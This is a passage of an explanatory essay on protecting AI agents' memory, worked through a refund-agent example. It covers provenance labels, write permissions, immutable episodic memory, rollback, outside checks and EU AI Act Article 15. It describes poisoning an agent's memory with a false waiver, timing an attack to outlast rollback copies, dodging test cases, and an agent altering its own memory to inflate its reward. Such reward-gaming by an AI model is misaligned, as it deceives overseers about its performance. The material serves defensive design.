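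The model had apparently compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say. This check caught the forged word when the trace was intact, but changing both the word and the trace defeated it, just as changing both the policy file and its checksum defeats a checksum test. An attacker would need deep access to the model to do this, so the experiment is better evidence of a weakness in self-checking than of a practical threat.

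### Provenance and permission to write

A provenance label records where an entry's content came from, which an authentication code does not. If the surrounding program had labelled the false waiver "copied from a supplier's catalogue", the refund agent could have treated it as a supplier's claim instead of the supervisor's decision. The program can then apply a rule about what each source may change, such as allowing a supplier to describe a product but only the supervisor to waive the refund limit.

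The label must stay with the information when the agent rewrites it. Suppose the agent combines the catalogue with ten customer messages in a weekly summary. If the program labels the summary "written by the agent", the supplier's claim will carry more authority than it should. A cautious program would give the summary the label of its least trusted source. But over time, nearly every note will draw on some untrusted document, and the agent may have hardly any notes it is allowed to use for decisions.

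A memory can also be false even when its label is accurate. The supervisor could misremember a date, or the warehouse system could report a parcel that never arrived. An investigator can use provenance to work out whom to ask and which other notes came from the same source.

Write permissions go further by stopping some changes from happening. The refund shop could divide them like this:

| Stored item | Who or what may change it |
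|---|---|
| The 30-day policy | The operator, with a signature |
| The record of what happened | A separate logging program, which can add entries but not alter them |
| Notes about routine work, such as how to trace a parcel | The agent, with source labels added by the surrounding program |
| Notes that affect who gets a refund | The agent may propose them, but the supervisor must approve them |
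| The update rule and the tests | Engineers, after a second engineer has reviewed the change |

With this arrangement, the false waiver would reach the supervisor as a proposal, as it would with the confirmation screen described earlier. But someone has to sort the notes correctly, and a note that "parcels from this carrier always arrive" looks like routine advice even though it could affect many refunds.

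### Memories the agent cannot edit

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for episodic memory, an agent's record of particular events it took part in. People should be able to read, add and delete these memories, and separate them from the rest of the system, but the agent itself should not add, delete or change them.

DeChant's main reason for preventing agents from altering their memories is accuracy. If an agent's reward depends on a report of its own performance, and the report depends on its memory, altering the memory may be easier than improving the performance. Something similar happened decades earlier in Eurisko, when one of its rules got itself credited with discoveries made by others. An agent that can't alter the record would have to perform better to increase its reward.

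DeChant accepts that memories must be edited when they are created, since a full recording of everything an agent sees would be too large to search or use. The proposal therefore works best if a separate program writes the record. If the agent writes its own summaries, any false ones will also be protected from later correction.

DeChant notes that when people recall an event, the memory can become unstable, so the brain has to store it again, and that people reinterpret past events in the light of what they learn later. An agent with a fixed record would lose some of this flexibility. If the refund agent recorded a customer as dishonest and later learned that the courier had lost the parcel, it could not correct the entry. It could add a comment elsewhere, but it would then have to find and read both. DeChant leaves open how much such restrictions would reduce an agent's usefulness, and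 nobody appears to have measured it.

A fixed record would not stop an agent from learning the wrong lesson. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner go to a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. Later, when it needs sugar for biscuits, it goes into the flat without asking, because it never understood that the owner had permission. Its memory of the event is accurate and unaltered. Preventing the mistake would require a check on how the robot uses its memories.

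Letting users edit an agent's memories also creates a risk. DeChant suggests that users might add episodes the agent never experienced, as examples of good or bad behaviour. An intruder who stole a user's password could plant harmful false memories the same way, so each addition would need a label and a record of who made it.

### Rollback and outside checks

When prevention fails, the operator can roll the agent back to an earlier saved state. This works well for accidents if someone notices them soon. But a false memory may have no effect for weeks. If the operator keeps daily copies for 14 days and the agent first acts on the false memory 21 days after storing it, every saved copy already contains it. An intruder who knows how long the operator keeps copies can wait until the clean ones have been deleted before making use of the false memory.

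Rolling back further also discards genuine learning. An agent that saves 50 notes a day would lose 1,050 in a 21-day rollback. With provenance records, the operator can instead remove only the notes that came from the catalogue and any later notes based on them. The operator must also remove the catalogue, or the agent may read it again and store the same waiver.

To know that a rollback is needed, somebody has to detect the problem, ideally with a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own memory. One option is to run test cases, as suggested earlier, on a copy of the agent on another machine. If corruption affects a fraction f of all cases, the chance that n randomly chosen test cases include at least one affected case is

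1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the accidental change from 30 to 300 days affects 20% of requests. With 200 test cases, the operator is practically certain to catch it. The false waiver affects only one of the shop's 400 suppliers. If each supplier receives an equal share of requests, f is 0.0025 and the chance of catching the waiver falls to 39%. An intruder who knows the test cases can pick a supplier that no test case mentions, which reduces the chance to zero.

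The operator can make this harder by changing the test cases daily and keeping them from the agent. A more thorough check would compare every refund with the delivery date in the order system before the shop pays it. It would catch both errors on the first affected refund, whatever the agent remembered. An intruder could attack that check too, but would have to break into a second system.

Like permissions outside the model, this kind of check works only for rules that a program can test. An operator might use a second model or a human reviewer to judge whether an assistant's advice was tactful or whether a summary left out the most important point, but either could be wrong. The second model should preferably not share the first one's memory, since a falsehood planted there could mislead both.

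### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also distinguishes faults from attacks in its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in employment, education or law enforcement. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists resilience to errors and faults separately from protection against cyberattacks, including the poisoning of data and models.

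Article 15(4) requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An accidental bit flip in a stored weight would come under Article 15(4), but Article 15(5) would apply if someone used Rowhammer to flip the same bit, even though the damage would be identical.

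Article 15(4) also covers some of the harm that a system does to itself by learning. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The refund agent creates a feedback loop of this kind when it learns from its own generous decisions. The provision less clearly covers an agent whose self-training gradually makes it refuse fewer harmful requests, because that change may not involve "biased outputs" in the usual sense.

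The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also open to dispute. Avižienis and colleagues count corrupt insiders as intruders, but an employee who misuses legitimate access may be neither unauthorised nor a third party. A customer who gives five stars whenever they get a refund they weren't owed is a third party, but the shop invited the rating. A court might have to decide whether the customer exploited a vulnerability or just used the service.

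These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The refund agent would probably fall outside both groups, because deciding refunds isn't among the uses the Act treats as high-risk.
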